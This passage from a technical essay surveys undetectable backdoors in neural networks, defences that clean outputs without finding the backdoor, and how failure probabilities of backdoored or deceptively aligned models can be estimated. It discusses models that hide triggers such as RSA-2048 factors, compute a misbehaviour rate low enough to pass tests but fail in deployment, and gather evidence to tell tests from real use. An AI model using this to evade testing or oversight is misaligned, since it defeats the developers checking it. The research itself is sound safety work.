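Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated puncturable function, but the Alignment Research Center finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense. On this view, a deceptively aligned model could contain an exception that is effectively hidden even though nobody deliberately hid it.

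Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa give a reason to doubt that cryptography would arise by accident. Cryptographic systems usually depend on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where a small change can destroy the security. Training on noisy data does not easily produce such structures. But the collisions in their random matrices show that a natural component of a network can contain cryptographic hardness. These collisions still fall short of a hidden exception in a trained model, because training never changes the matrix and a collision leaves the output almost unchanged.

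*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post from the center, concludes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights. The post describes indistinguishability obfuscation as hiding everything except a program's answers, which is more than the definition guarantees. For run-time detection, though, the theorem about circuits supports the post's conclusion without that stronger property.

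The looser argument needs more support than the difficulty people have reading networks. The theorem rules out detection by any efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. Machine code is also hard for people to read, but analysts with good tools regularly work out what a program does. For the theorem's conclusion to extend to trained networks, better tools would have to fail on them too.

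Paul Christiano's favourite example of a naturally hidden difference, in the center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, comes from the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n and passes n if the remainder is a. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers fail within a few tries, but Carmichael numbers pass for every a because of coincidences among their factors. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Below a million, there are 43 Carmichael numbers and 78,498 primes.

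A network that had learned only the Fermat test would treat 561 as prime, and its calculation would contain no sign that 561 had passed by coincidence. A better test can be used to distinguish 561 from a prime by checking smaller powers. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder would have to be 1 or 560. Efficient tests of this kind date only from the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test.

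So a rare failure in a simple calculation can go undetected, even without an attacker, until someone has a new mathematical idea. But this example also shows that a lack of known methods is weak evidence that none exist. For every function Christiano knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known efficient way to tell them apart. He still put only about a 20 percent chance on a general principle that such mechanisms are always distinguishable, in a form strong enough to catch an AI that tampers with its overseers' sensors.

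The networks that training typically produces would also have to be infeasible to analyse, which nobody has shown. A proof that some networks are infeasible to analyse is not enough, for the same reason that using formulas from an NP-hard problem is not enough to hide a backdoor.

A mostly unreadable trained network might still contain a readable sign that it is deceptive. An obfuscator removes every efficiently detectable difference between programs with the same behaviour, but there is no comparable reason for training to make a deceptive model look like a benign one. For the looser argument to work, the part of the network that detects the end of training would have to be hard to tell apart from whatever a benign model uses to track dates and events.

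Trained networks also differ from the theorem's f because they learn their behaviour from data. The pseudorandom function is infeasible to learn from examples, so a defender cannot find the right answer on x* by relearning it. If a defender can efficiently learn a model's normal behaviour, the difficulty must come from the exception instead. Retraining could still fail to remove the exception, because every retrained model might learn it too.

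A capable model could also have a cryptographic trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, without any obfuscation in its weights. Someone who could read the network might then see the plan to wait for that trigger.

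## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The impossibility proofs so far are about distinguishing a backdoored network from an honest one, or a trigger from an ordinary input. A defender can avoid both tasks by treating every network, or every input, as if an attacker had tampered with it. Or Zamir, who co-wrote "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The difficulty is removing whatever an attacker might have planted while keeping the network useful.

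### Averaging over random noise

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such procedure in the same paper as their backdoors. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier h on all of them and uses the most common answer. If ε is a list of independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the new classifier is

g(x) = the label that h(x + ε) takes most often.

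A small trigger then stops working, because the noisy copies of x and of the triggered input x′ have almost the same distribution. If x and x′ are σ/10 apart, the share of copies that h rejects differs by at most 4 percentage points between them, whatever h computes. If h rejects 60 percent of the copies of x, it must reject at least 56 percent of the copies of x′, so g rejects both.

In the MIT lecture, Vafa gives a sharper version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a fraction p of the noisy copies get the winning label, g gives that label to every input within a distance

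R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. With 97.7 percent agreement R is 2σ, and with an even split it is zero. The signature backdoor in a colour photograph changes at most 513 values by 1 each, a distance of at most about 23. At 97.7 percent agreement, noise with a standard deviation of about 11.5 rules out every trigger of that size, on values that run from 0 to 255. Much weaker noise would already spoil the signature, but an attacker could design a different trigger to survive it.

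Goldwasser and colleagues treat h as malicious, so they make assumptions only about the correct answers and the distribution of inputs. The correct answers must vary smoothly. Vafa describes the condition as local Lipschitz continuity, which for a function f means that nearby inputs satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Noise moves an input with d coordinates by about σ√d, so it can change f by about Lσ√d, and this must be small for the averaged answer to stay accurate. Increasing σ protects against larger triggers but blurs together applications that deserve different answers. In the limit, g gives every applicant the same answer.

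Some networks cannot tolerate enough noise for the averaging defence to work. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) did not test this defence, but the formula for the features suggests that it would fail. With 10,000 coordinates, the features keep most of their correlation only if σ is around 0.001, whereas the backdoor key moves the input by more than 2. Noise strong enough to cover that distance would destroy the correlation completely.

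Averaging over noisy copies of an input also fails if the attacker corrupts the whole neighbourhood around that input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret list of favoured people. The attacker can make the detector approve every filing that resembles a favoured person's, so the noisy copies all get the same wrong answer. These filings can be such a small part of the input distribution that the detector's measured accuracy doesn't change.

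Deceptive alignment would have the same effect as a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center mentions averaging a model's outputs over slightly altered versions of an input as a way to counter a trigger when it appears. But if a model misbehaves whenever it concludes that the year is 2032, small changes to the wording of a document from 2032 will not help.

### Asking about unrelated inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one work out the answer on any input from the answers on random inputs. Their method therefore does not rely on inputs near the suspicious one.

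Take the linear function f(x) = 7x + 3, computed modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. A contractor supplies a program that computes f correctly except at x = 20, where it returns 0 instead of 42. The defender knows that f is linear but doesn't know the coefficients or where the program fails. To get the answer at 20, the defender picks a random number b, say 31, and runs the program at 20 + b and 20 + 2b. It returns 57 for 51 and 72 for 82. Any linear function satisfies f(20) = 2f(20 + b) − f(20 + 2b), so the defender computes 2 × 57 − 72 and gets the correct value, 42.

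Each query on its own is a uniformly random number, so the attacker cannot target the program's errors at these queries. If the program is wrong on at most 16 of the 101 inputs, both answers are right at least 68 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of b and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points instead of two.

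Real numbers complicate this, because a step along a line from the input could leave the region where the network is accurate. Suppose the correct interest rate for a loan is a linear function of n numbers describing the applicant, and applicants are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. For an applicant x*, the defender draws a random point x from the ball and then a second point x′ on the line from x* through x. Choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put it too close to x* too often, since in many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. If the line has length t from x* to the edge of the ball, the distance r from x* to x′ should have density n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ, which makes x′ uniformly distributed over the ball too.

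Suppose the network outputs a rate of 5.6 percent at x, which is 0.9 away from x*, and 4.4 percent at x′, which is 0.6 away. The rate rises by 1.2 percentage points over a distance of 0.3, or 4 points per unit. Extending the line back to x* gives a rate of 4.4 − 0.6 × 4 = 2 percent, which doesn't depend on the network's output at x* itself.

This extrapolation magnifies small errors. If both quotes could be off by 0.01, the result could be off by 0.05. In high dimensions the two distances are usually almost equal, and the magnification grows roughly in proportion to n. The defender therefore discards the pairs that would magnify errors most and takes the median of the remaining estimates.

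Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that, for every input x*, the defender's result is within δ of the correct linear function except with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ. The defender draws 320s pairs of points and needs no labelled data. For s = 20, this takes up to 12,800 queries and the failure probability is below one in 100 million, regardless of the number of dimensions n. The guarantee requires the network to be within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on at least 99 percent of inputs. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, its error on those inputs can be at most 0.00005.

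### What counts as a clean answer

In the formal definition of security, the defender specifies an ideal source of clean models for each data distribution, without reference to the supplied network. The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same as the ideal source's for every sufficiently accurate network an attacker might supply. The definition covers backdoors without mentioning them, because a backdoor in the supplied network can have essentially no effect on the output of a secure defence.

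The defender can test the network's accuracy on trusted examples before starting. The defender must still assume that the correct answers have the required structure and that the attacker cannot control that structure.

In the run-time detection game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker controls the input distribution, but the trigger is random. The cleaning theorems hold even when the attacker chooses the trigger x*, but they assume the attacker does not control the distribution, and they make much stronger assumptions about the task.

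### Which functions the theorems cover

The procedure for linear functions is a local mitigator, which cleans one answer at a time, whereas a global mitigator produces a complete new classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct a global mitigator for functions they call Fourier-heavy, which take n bits as input, each written as +1 or −1.

Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its bits. For example, if −1 means "true", then

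x₁ AND x₂ = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

A function is τ-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The defender queries the supplied network using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which efficiently finds all products with large weights. If the network is accurate enough, the attacker can shift each weight by at most τ/3. Products with nonzero weights in the true function then keep weights of at least 2τ/3 in size, while all others have weights of at most τ/3, so every accurate network gives the same list. The defender then estimates the weights of the listed products from trusted labelled examples, so the attacker has no influence over the new classifier.

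| Correct answers are close to | Result | Accuracy the supplied network needs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | One answer at a time, within δ | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One answer at a time, within δ | Within δ/(4(80nd²)ᵈ) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs |
| A τ-heavy function with yes-or-no answers | A complete classifier | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |

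All three theorems require uniformly distributed inputs, over a known convex region for the linear and polynomial cases and over all bit strings for the heavy functions. They also require a very accurate network. Decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits are heavy with τ = 1/512, so the network may be wrong on only about one input in 38 million. Confirming that would take at least tens of millions of trusted examples. Cleaning saves computation, because it takes polynomial time, while the standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, which is 2¹⁰⁰ here.

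For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, the network's usual error must be more than a quadrillion times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Some gap between the two errors is unavoidable. In 100 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)² equals 1 at the centre of the ball but averages less than 0.001 over the whole ball. A network that always outputs 0 therefore looks almost perfect on random inputs, and a defender who can only query that network can't work out that the output at the centre should be 1.

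Trusted examples improve the linear result if the random errors in the true labels are symmetric and not too large. The defender can measure the network's average bias and subtract it, so the attacker cannot push the expected answer for a chosen applicant up or down. The error also grows more slowly with n, but because of the constants in the proof, the stated improvement from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10) applies only when n is extremely large.

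Some assumption about the data is necessary. A 2009 theorem of Vitaly Feldman implies that queries to a labelling function give essentially no advantage over random examples when a learner must work for every distribution. Without an assumption about the data, cleaning a network would therefore be as hard as training a new one.

### Cleaning an answer and flagging an input

In a classification task, a defender who can recover the right label for an input can also detect a trigger by comparing that label with the network's answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study two defences against inputs chosen to fool a model. Detection means flagging such inputs and mitigation means answering them correctly, in both cases without spoiling performance on ordinary inputs. They prove that for classification, one defence is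 possible exactly when the other is.

Comparing answers no longer works for generative tasks, because an input can have many correct outputs. One can construct a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection. The result assumes strongly unforgeable signatures; short, publicly checkable proofs that reveal nothing but their conclusion; and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted.

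The October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, reframes the result to compare fixed defences with defences that do more work after seeing the input. Its example uses a long computation whose steps nobody can skip. An input certifies that someone has reached step ℓ, and a correct output must certify step ℓ + √ℓ or later. The attacker feeds a trained model its own outputs until the required step is beyond the reach of the training budget and the model fails.

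Half of the ordinary inputs have their step number encrypted, so the attacker can encrypt the difficult input to make it look like one of them. A model fixed in advance cannot answer it correctly, and no efficient rule can flag it. But a defender who waits for the input can continue the computation under encryption. If training took a trillion steps, about a million more are enough, ignoring smaller factors. The defender does this work for every encrypted input without learning which are difficult. This version also assumes that some computations cannot be sped up by running parts in parallel, and that anyone can efficiently check their progress.

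Gluch and colleagues assume that whoever trains the model is honest, so the separation applies to adversarial inputs, not planted backdoors. Even in classification, the equivalence concerns flagging inputs rather than judging a network in advance.

### Bounding the failures of the cleaned network

In the linear example, suppose the catastrophe detector C flags only answers that differ from the correct function's value by more than δ. The cleaned system's failure probability is then at most 4e⁻ˢ on every input distribution, including one chosen by the holder of the backdoor key, provided the key holder cannot predict the defender's random draws. For s = 40, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The defender needs at most 25,600 queries per answer to achieve this bound, whereas establishing a similar one by random testing would take more than 10¹⁷ samples.

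The bound on the cleaned system is the same whether the original network fails on no inputs or on nearly 1 percent of them, so a developer who can use the cleaned system doesn't need to estimate the original's failure probability. An extreme case is the Alignment Research Center's family of functions, which output 0 either on every input or on all but one input, where they output 1. If 0 is always the right answer, replacing any of these functions with one that always returns 0 makes the failure probability exactly zero, even though no efficient method can tell which kind the original function was.

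Large language models are far outside the classes that these theorems cover. Prompts are not uniformly distributed over a convex region, and no known low-degree polynomial comes close to describing the right responses. To use the same method, a defender would need to turn a prompt into several others, each looking like a random ordinary prompt, and then calculate the right response to the original from the model's responses to the others. Vafa's lecture lists as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

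A language model also has many acceptable responses to most prompts, so a defender cannot simply take a median or a majority vote. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of structure that are common in real data, and for methods that use the network's weights. All their current constructions only query the network.

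## How often a backdoored network fails on natural inputs

A developer who cannot remove any backdoor from a language model may still want to know how often the model will fail. A model with an undetectable backdoor fails almost exactly as often as an honestly trained one, as long as nobody with the backdoor key chooses the inputs. An estimator that misses the backdoor can therefore give a nearly correct failure rate for natural inputs while greatly understating the danger from someone who has the key.

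### Why hidden triggers are rare

Take an observer who draws one input x from a natural distribution D, runs a network on it, and outputs the verdict of the catastrophe detector C. The observer outputs 1 with a probability equal to the network's failure probability on D, averaged over the random choices in training. If D is easy to sample and C is efficient, so is this observer. A black-box undetectable backdoor must therefore make almost no difference to the result:

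|average of P(C(h(x)) = 1) − average of P(C(h̃(x)) = 1)| is negligible,

where h is an honest network and h̃ a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows directly from their definition of undetectability. The bound also covers any other distribution that someone without the key can sample, such as the inputs that a red team's program generates.

A bound on the average also limits individual networks. If backdoored networks fail with an average probability of 10⁻³⁰, at most one in 10¹⁵ can have a failure probability above 10⁻¹⁵. An undetectable backdoor also can't noticeably change larger error rates. If it always raised a classifier's error rate from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, the classifier would make about 11,000 errors on a million labelled inputs instead of 10,000, a difference of ten standard deviations.

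The bound may not hold when nobody can efficiently recognise a failure. Suppose a model encrypts every plan it outputs, and only the attacker can decrypt them. An honest version encrypts harmless plans, so its failure probability is 0, while a dishonest version encrypts harmful plans and has a failure probability of 1. An observer who sees only the encrypted text cannot tell the two versions apart.

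The signature backdoor does not need this condition, because h̃ differs from h only on inputs that carry a valid signature. For any definition of failure, the failure probabilities of h and h̃ therefore differ by at most the probability that a natural input carries a valid signature. That probability is negligible, because otherwise anyone could forge signatures by sampling natural inputs.

In a signature scheme with 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A natural input amounts to a single unintentional attempt at forging a signature, so the backdoor adds at most about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹, to the failure probability. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would take 2,700 years to receive 10¹⁵ inputs, and the chance that any of them would trigger the backdoor by accident is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

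### Failure rates when the weights are statistically close

The backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* leaves the distribution of the weights almost unchanged. A network's failure probability on a fixed D depends only on its weights, so the distribution of failure probabilities must be almost unchanged as well. For every threshold t,

|P(an honest network's failure probability exceeds t) − P(a backdoored network's exceeds t)| ≤ ε,

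where ε is the total variation distance between the two kinds of network. This holds even if C takes unlimited computation and nobody can sample D efficiently, as long as D does not depend on the key.

For a first layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, ε is about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 2 percent of honest networks fail more than once in a billion inputs, then at most about 12 percent of backdoored networks do. This bound is less reassuring than the one for signatures because, taken alone, it would allow one backdoored network in ten to fail on every input.

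A lemma in the same paper gives a better bound for very rare failures, although the paper does not use it for this purpose. Let R be the average, over backdoored networks, of how many times likelier the attacker is than an honest trainer to produce those particular weights. The logarithm of R is called the Rényi divergence. For any event,

P(event with a backdoored network) ≤ √(R × P(event with an honest network)).

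In the example, R is close to 1. Let the event be that a randomly trained network fails on one random input from D. If this happens once in 10¹⁸ tries with honest networks, it happens at most about once in a billion tries with backdoored ones, and if it never happens with honest networks, it never happens with backdoored ones either.

### Triggers that tests miss but users encounter

A cryptographic proof describes what happens as keys grow longer, but a real trigger has a fixed length. In the simple checksum backdoor, any given input matches a randomly chosen n-bit secret with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If every match causes a failure, and matches on different inputs are roughly independent, the consequences for a million tests and ten trillion uses are as follows.

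| Length of the secret | Failure probability | Chance that 10⁶ tests find a failure | Expected failures in 10¹³ uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁻⁶ | 61% | 9.5 million |
| 30 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09% | 9,300 |
| 40 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1 in 1.1 million | 9 |
| 60 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 1 in 10¹² | 0.000009 |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | about 3 in 10³³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The tests will almost certainly miss the 40-bit trigger, but the chance that it never goes off in ten trillion uses is only about 1 in 9,000. A service with ten billion uses a day would reach ten trillion in under three years. Triggers of 24 to 41 bits have at least a 90 percent chance of escaping the tests and at least a 90 percent chance of causing a failure within ten trillion uses.

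The assumption of independence matters. The checksum counts how many numbers in each part of the input are not negative. If a loan application contains only ages, incomes and other numbers that are never negative, every application gives the same 40 bits. The network then fails on every application for one in a trillion secrets, and never fails by accident for the rest. The failure rate averaged over secrets is still 2⁻⁴⁰, but each network's own rate is either 0 or 1.

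An attacker who plans to sell triggers has little reason to choose a 40-bit secret, since a longer one requires changing only a few more numbers in the input. Failure rates in this range are more of a concern with deceptive models. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI typically spends more time in deployment than in training. Even an AI that cannot tell the two apart could misbehave at random, with a probability low enough to get through training but high enough that it eventually misbehaves in deployment.

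The best rate for such a model is easy to calculate. With N tests and M uses, the probability of passing every test and then failing at least once in use is highest when the failure probability is

ln(1 + M/N) / M.

For a million tests and ten trillion uses, this rate is about 1.6 in a trillion. A model that failed at that rate would have a 99.9998 percent chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use, even with no trigger and no way to detect tests.

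An estimator that reads the weights could easily find the plain 40-bit checksum, because the comparison is visible there, but an obfuscated check would be much harder to find. Kalavasis and colleagues hide a check for a secret seed inside an obfuscated circuit. Suppose an attacker shortened the seed to 40 bits and left out the signature check. If no attack on the obfuscator or the generator were faster than trying seeds, telling this network from a harmless one would take on the order of 2⁴⁰ attempts. An estimator limited to the computation of a million runs could not tell a failure probability of 10⁻¹² from zero, yet the network would fail about nine times in ten trillion uses.

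Kalavasis and colleagues do not consider such short seeds, and their theorem gives no guarantee at a fixed length. But the example shows how obfuscation could defeat estimation even when every input is natural and the failures are common enough to matter. Existing experiments do not test probabilities this low. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and a 40-bit trigger is about a thousand times rarer than the rarest of these.

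### Absolute and relative error

Suppose a network's failure probability is either 0 or 2⁻ⁿ, and no efficient algorithm can determine which. An estimator that always returns 0 has an absolute error (the difference between the estimate and the true probability) of at most 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, a developer who cared only about natural inputs could ignore this error.

No efficient estimator, however, can be right to within a constant factor in both cases, because its answers would reveal which network it had.

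The argument also works when neither probability is zero. Suppose one kind of network fails with probability a, another with a larger probability b, and no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. An estimator must give nearly the same spread of answers for both, so it cannot reliably beat either of these errors on both kinds:

- an absolute error of (b − a)/2
- a relative error of a factor of √(b/a)

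With a = 2⁻²⁵⁶ and b = 2⁻¹²⁸, the first is around 10⁻³⁹ and the second is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, so the same estimator can be very accurate by one measure and useless by the other.

For natural inputs, absolute error usually matters more than relative error. If a system will run M times, an absolute error of e changes the predicted number of failures by M × e. A developer who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any failure in ten trillion uses needs to know whether the failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁵, and can ignore the difference between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle similarly allows an estimator with time for k runs to return 0 whenever the true probability is below about 1/k.

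The center's family of functions on N inputs, half of which output 1 on a single input, shows why 0 is not always the most sensible answer. The center considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate for a randomly chosen member, because it is the average failure probability across the family. It also has half the expected squared error of answering 0:

½ × (1/N)² = 1/(2N²) for the answer 0, and (1/(2N))² = 1/(4N²) for the answer 1/(2N).

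Suppose N is 2⁴⁰ and an insurer covers ten trillion customers, each of whom runs a different function from the family once. The insurer should expect four or five claims. A price based on a failure probability of 1/(2N) would cover them, but a price based on 0 would not. The estimate doesn't show which customers have a dangerous function, though. If one customer ran a single function ten trillion times, the expected number of failures would be either 0 or about 9, depending on the function. A developer choosing between two models from this family would get the same estimate for both.

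The center uses the example to criticise some of its own early methods. One way to estimate a failure probability is to model the network's internal activations, layer by layer, and see how often the modelled activations lead to failure. If the estimator allows only activations that some real input could produce, its estimate can be positive only when a failing input exists. For this family of functions, nobody can efficiently establish that such an input exists, so the estimator generally has to return 0.

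Allowing impossible activations causes a different problem, because the estimate can then be much too high. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no property of its input twice and fails catastrophically if the two results differ. The results always match, but an estimator that doesn't account for the repetition may treat them as independent coin tosses and report a failure probability of one half. The center suggests that a better estimator might use summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any real distribution of activations fit them all.

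Even then, the answer 1/(2N) depends on knowing how someone chose the function. If the attacker picked a function that outputs 1 somewhere, the right answer is 1/N. A finished network is not labeled with its family, so an estimator must get that information elsewhere.

### When someone supplies the trigger

Small absolute errors are much less comforting when someone has a reason to look for triggers or sell them. If p is a classifier's failure probability on natural inputs and a share q of its real inputs are triggers, its failure probability in use is

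(1 − q)p + q.

With a 128-bit signature backdoor, the probability p that a natural input triggers a failure is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If one loan application in a million comes from a customer who bought a trigger, the classifier fails about once in a million applications. A correct estimate of p would then understate the failure rate in use by a factor of about 3 × 10³². Nothing in the network determines q, the fraction of applications that carry a trigger.

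The Alignment Research Center suggests broadening D by adding noise to the training inputs, which makes unusual inputs more likely. In the extreme case, D is uniform over all possible inputs and includes any trigger that exists. But the center warns that the failures this D includes may be unrealistic and may make up a small fraction of those that matter in practice. For a signature backdoor, choosing every bit at random is also no more likely to produce a valid signature, so the estimate stays tiny.

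The same problem can arise without an attacker. The deceptive model discussed earlier is triggered by the prime factors of RSA-2048. If both factors have 1,024 bits, there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. Until someone publishes the factors, a tester who inserts random primes of that size into documents would trigger the model about once in 10³⁰⁵ tries.

A model could use other signals. The center mentions a puzzle that the model predicts people will solve, or a prediction about the future based on "arcane sociological principles". If the model can predict that it will receive a particular input and testers cannot produce that input, their tests will not show how the model responds to it.

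Such a small estimate is also a poor training signal. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour generalises adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. A penalty of 10⁻³⁰⁵ would be much smaller than the noise in training. It is also far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can store.

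The developer could instead use the logarithm of the estimate, which would be about −305 in base ten, but this requires an estimator with small relative error. Even an absolute error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would hide the difference between a model that is triggered by the factors and one that is not. The hardness results rule out small relative error for arbitrary networks.

### Distributions nobody can sample

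An estimator that does not draw samples could work with a distribution that nobody knows how to sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a training scheme in which one program adjusts the input distribution D to make failures more likely while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. The center wants D to be flexible enough to include distributions that are infeasible to sample, so that developers who don't know the factors of RSA-2048 can still train a model not to fail when those factors appear in its input.

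For example, let D* consist of ordinary documents with the two prime factors of RSA-2048 inserted. This defines D* precisely, although nobody can yet produce one of the documents. An estimator that reads the model's weights might find a part that multiplies two numbers from the document, compares the product with RSA-2048, and starts the bad behaviour if they match. They always match on D*, so the estimator can estimate that the model's failure probability is close to 1, which gives developers a strong signal to train against.

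Hilton gives a similar example, the distribution of inputs whose hash starts with a long run of zeros. The method would also work against a readable signature backdoor. For example, a bank that finds the verification key in its classifier can define D* as applications with a valid signature under that key and with y set to 0, the value that produces an approval. The bank can deduce that the classifier approves all of these applications, even though it cannot sign any of them.

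Testers need limits on how they define D*, because any model with even one failing input has a failure probability of 1 on the distribution "inputs on which this model fails". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two conditions that Paul Christiano proposed for such descriptions of inputs, which he calls pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model behaves unacceptably on any, it must be easy for an adversary to find one. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but a distribution of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone is not.

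The RSA-2048 and signature-key triggers both fit the allowed form, because a tester can define them without mentioning the model's behaviour. The tester still has to know the condition X. A tester who can read the check in the network can copy X from it. If the check is obfuscated, the tester has to guess X or learn it from another source.

### When nobody can read the check

A tester might be able to guess the condition that triggers the backdoor, because the number of famous unsolved puzzles is limited and the tester could write down a distribution for each. But if the network is obfuscated, even the right guess may not help.

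Suppose someone publishes a 256-bit string r as a puzzle whose solution is a 128-bit seed that a pseudorandom generator stretches into r. One obfuscated network fails catastrophically when its input contains the solution. Another obfuscated network of the same size doesn't check for the solution and never fails. The tester correctly guesses that this puzzle matters and defines D* as documents that contain its solution. On D*, the first network's failure probability is 1 and the second's is 0.

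A small extension of the argument that Kalavasis and colleagues use for obfuscated classifiers shows that no efficient estimator can tell these two networks apart, even if it knows r. Such an estimator therefore gives nearly the same answers for both, so its error cannot reliably be below ½ for both.

Kalavasis and colleagues do not apply their argument to estimation. On a distribution that nobody can sample, two indistinguishable networks can have failure probabilities as far apart as 0 and 1, so even a good absolute estimate can be infeasible. This does not contradict the bound for natural inputs, which requires a distribution D that someone can sample.

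The formal goal in *Competing with sampling* does not require success in such cases. The Alignment Research Center asks for accuracy on average over random questions about a network, because a worst-case question could contain an arbitrary program with no explanation of its structure. Hilton likewise accepts that an estimator may need advice that points out the backdoor. The center also hopes that estimators can eventually use all the information an AI system has about its future inputs. In the RSA example, the estimator would need the model's prediction that someone will publish the factors, but not the factors themselves, which the model does not have either.

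### Models that mistake a test for the real thing

A model that misbehaves only when it is given a correct factorisation doesn't have to judge whether a situation is real. Most other signs that training is over are less reliable, so a deceptive model that relies on them will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and misbehave. This raises its failure probability on the test distribution.

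The lemma about backdoored weights gives a lower limit on how often this must happen. It holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to real opportunities and the tests that imitate them. Let R now be the average, over real opportunities, of how many times likelier that exact input is in reality than in a test. Then

P(the model acts in a test) ≥ P(the model acts on a real opportunity)² / R.

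Suppose R is 500 million and the model acts on half of its real opportunities. It must then also act in at least one test in two billion, however intelligent it is. If better tests reduce R to 10,000, the minimum rises to one test in 40,000. A more cautious model can lower the minimum by passing up real opportunities. With R at 500 million, a model that acts on only one real opportunity in a thousand could act in as few as about 2 in 10¹⁵ tests.

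For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests making tests harder to recognise by randomising details that testers cannot predict, such as the president's name. With enough variation, some documents in the distribution might pass the model's checks. If a document must get eight details right to pass and each has 100 possibilities, only one document in 10¹⁶ will pass. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an estimator that found the eight checks inside the model could work out what would happen if they all passed.

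The limit is weaker for models that collect evidence over time. If a model reads 100 independent documents before acting, and R is 2 for each, the combined R is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The model could then act on half of its real opportunities but fail in tests with a probability as low as 2 × 10⁻³¹. A single document containing the factors of RSA-2048 can have a similar effect, because once the factors are published, they are far more likely to appear in reality than in any test written beforehand.

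When a backdoored network fails on natural inputs at a rate like one in two billion, estimating that rate is much easier than finding a cryptographic trigger. A benign model would almost never act catastrophically by accident, so an estimator can tell the two models apart if its absolute error is well below one in two billion, even if its relative error on the benign model is very large.

The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the catastrophe detector C. The center notes that the comparison still works if C recognises only a small share of catastrophic actions. If C catches 1 percent of them, the detected rate falls from one in two billion to one in 200 billion, which may still be far above the benign model's rate. False alarms are a bigger problem. If C wrongly flags one harmless action in 100 million, false alarms are 20 times as common as the deceptive model's catastrophic actions,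 and both models can have almost the same estimated failure probability.

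## Guarantees that refer to the training process instead of the weights

Two obfuscated networks can look the same to every efficient observer even though, on some input distribution, one always fails and the other never does. An efficient estimator given only the weights therefore cannot be accurate for both. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that a developer also has information from running the training. An estimator would then need only the information available to the process that produced the weights, and would not have to work for arbitrary weights.

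### How someone chose the formula

The center illustrates this with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables, some of them negated, with OR. An assignment makes every variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause comes out true. For example, 20 of the 32 possible assignments, or 62.5 percent, satisfy

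(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃ OR NOT x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₄ OR x₅).

If a model acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a formula F, its failure probability on random inputs is the fraction of assignments that satisfy F. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can calculate this fraction for every large formula, or even estimate it to within a constant factor.

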